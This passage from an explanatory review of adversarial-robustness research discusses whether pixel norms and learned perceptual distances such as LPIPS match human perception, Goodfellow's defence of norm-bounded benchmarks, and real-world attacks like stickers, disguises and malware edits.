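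Norms were also a poor guide to what people notice in other experiments. In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019), twenty people picked the images most similar to an original from a set of up to twenty. Their choices were consistent with each other but differed from a ranking by L1. In *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (2019), Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues report that L0, L2 and L-infinity do not correlate with human judgement. They also published a collection of human ratings for testing alternative measures.

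### Perceptual distances

SSIM is one alternative to norms, but it has the same two faults. Its maximum score is 1, for identical images, but the horse and its slightly transformed copy score only 0.36. When Sharif and colleagues swapped one actor's face for another's in a photograph, the result scored 0.95 against the original, higher than the 0.87 they got by adding noise to the original.

Learned distances compare how a neural network responds to two images instead of comparing their pixels. The best known is LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity). Laidlaw and colleagues (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, asked people to spot adversarial images from seven kinds of attack, including L2, L-infinity, recolouring and small spatial distortions, each at three strengths. How easily people spotted the images had a correlation of 0.94 with LPIPS distance computed using AlexNet,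 an early image classifier.

Sen and colleagues had found that network features gave a much worse result. On the macaw image, scattered red dots became noticeable at a feature distance of 1.8 and PGD noise at 13.6. But they took the features from the last hidden layer of Inception-v3, the network the PGD attack was designed to fool. The attack had changed those features as much as it could, so the test was about as hard as possible for a learned distance.

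Laidlaw and colleagues also used LPIPS in adversarial training, replacing the norm ball with the set of images within a given LPIPS distance. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) describes the resulting defence as generalising well to attacks not used in training. But this set has a different shape from any norm ball, so robustness to perturbations inside it does not guarantee robustness at a particular L2 or L-infinity budget, and the defence still needs the usual norm-bounded tests.

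A learned distance such as LPIPS is computed by a neural network, which attackers can also fool, so an LPIPS budget is only as reliable as that network. The 2023 paper starts from cases where a metric's ranking of which of two images looks more like a third matches people's. Adding a perturbation too small to see often reverses the metric's ranking but not people's.

### The case for keeping norms

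Sen and colleagues looked at 32 papers, 27 of which used pixel norms in attacks. Each of the 27 had over 100 citations. Half of them used norms because other papers did, and a fifth assumed without evidence that norms match human perception.

Better reasons for using a norm are that it takes one line to compute and gives every laboratory the same answer. Because the constraint is simple, there are also exact formulas for the best step for a linear loss, the projection onto a ball and the radius of a certificate. None of this would hold for a distance computed by a deep network, and results would change whenever someone retrained that network.

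Goodfellow defended norm balls in 2018 as a way to label test images. Testing a classifier on new images requires correct labels, and asking people to label every attack is slow and expensive. A norm ball lets the tester copy the label of a known image to every image inside the ball. On this view, the budget should be as large as possible without changing the correct label, and it doesn't matter whether people can see the perturbation. Goodfellow calls the result a "toy game" that is useful for basic research because it is clear and hard to win, but says it does not model real security threats.

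This answers the complaint that norms measure visibility badly, but not the findings of Tramèr and colleagues that a change within the budget can alter the correct label. By Goodfellow's own standard, a budget of 0.3 is therefore too large for MNIST. A smaller budget would fix this. The standard budgets for photographs are far smaller than any change that altered an object's class in these studies.

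Goodfellow had also hoped that the defences that did best on the toy problem of norm-bounded attacks would work outside the norm ball too, but by 2018 the best ones still did not.

### Attackers outside the benchmarks

Norms seldom describe the limits on real attackers. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* gives fake eyeglasses, stickers and 3D-printed objects as examples of attacks that are difficult even to specify mathematically. A sticker can have any colours but covers only part of the scene. L0 comes closest to describing this, but it lets an attacker scatter the changed values anywhere, while a sticker stays in one piece. A sticker also has to work from different distances and in different light. A sticker that covers 4% of an ImageNet photograph can change about 6,000 values, and if each changes by 0.1, the L1 norm of the change is about 600, or 15 times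 the standard budget.

Whether a change has to be invisible depends on who is looking. Sharif and colleagues give the example of someone wearing a disguise at an airport to mislead a face-recognition system. Security staff can stop a person who looks suspicious, so the disguise has to seem normal, but nobody compares it with a photograph of the same person without it. Sen and colleagues make a similar point about their own experiment, in which participants could always return to the original image, whereas an inspector usually can't.

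Some attackers don't need to alter anything. Goodfellow photographed an apple in a mesh bag, and a leading image-recognition system returned only the tag "material". An attacker can look for a mistake like this and submit the same image repeatedly. This attacker needs only one failure, so robust accuracy, which is an average over many images, is a poor measure of the threat.

Norms fit other kinds of data even less well. For malware detection, Goodfellow suggests considering changes that preserve what a program does. Changing one byte can break a program, while adding thousands of unused bytes may not affect it, so neither the number nor the size of the changes is a sensible limit. Sound recordings are more like images because an attacker can shift their values slightly. But whether a listener hears a change depends on its pitch and on how loud the recording is at that moment, and a single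 limit for the whole recording doesn't account for either.

An L-infinity or L2 budget best describes an attacker who sends a digital image straight to a classifier and must keep it almost identical to an original that someone can check. An L1 or L0 budget suits an attacker who can alter a few values freely, such as one who retouches small details in a file.
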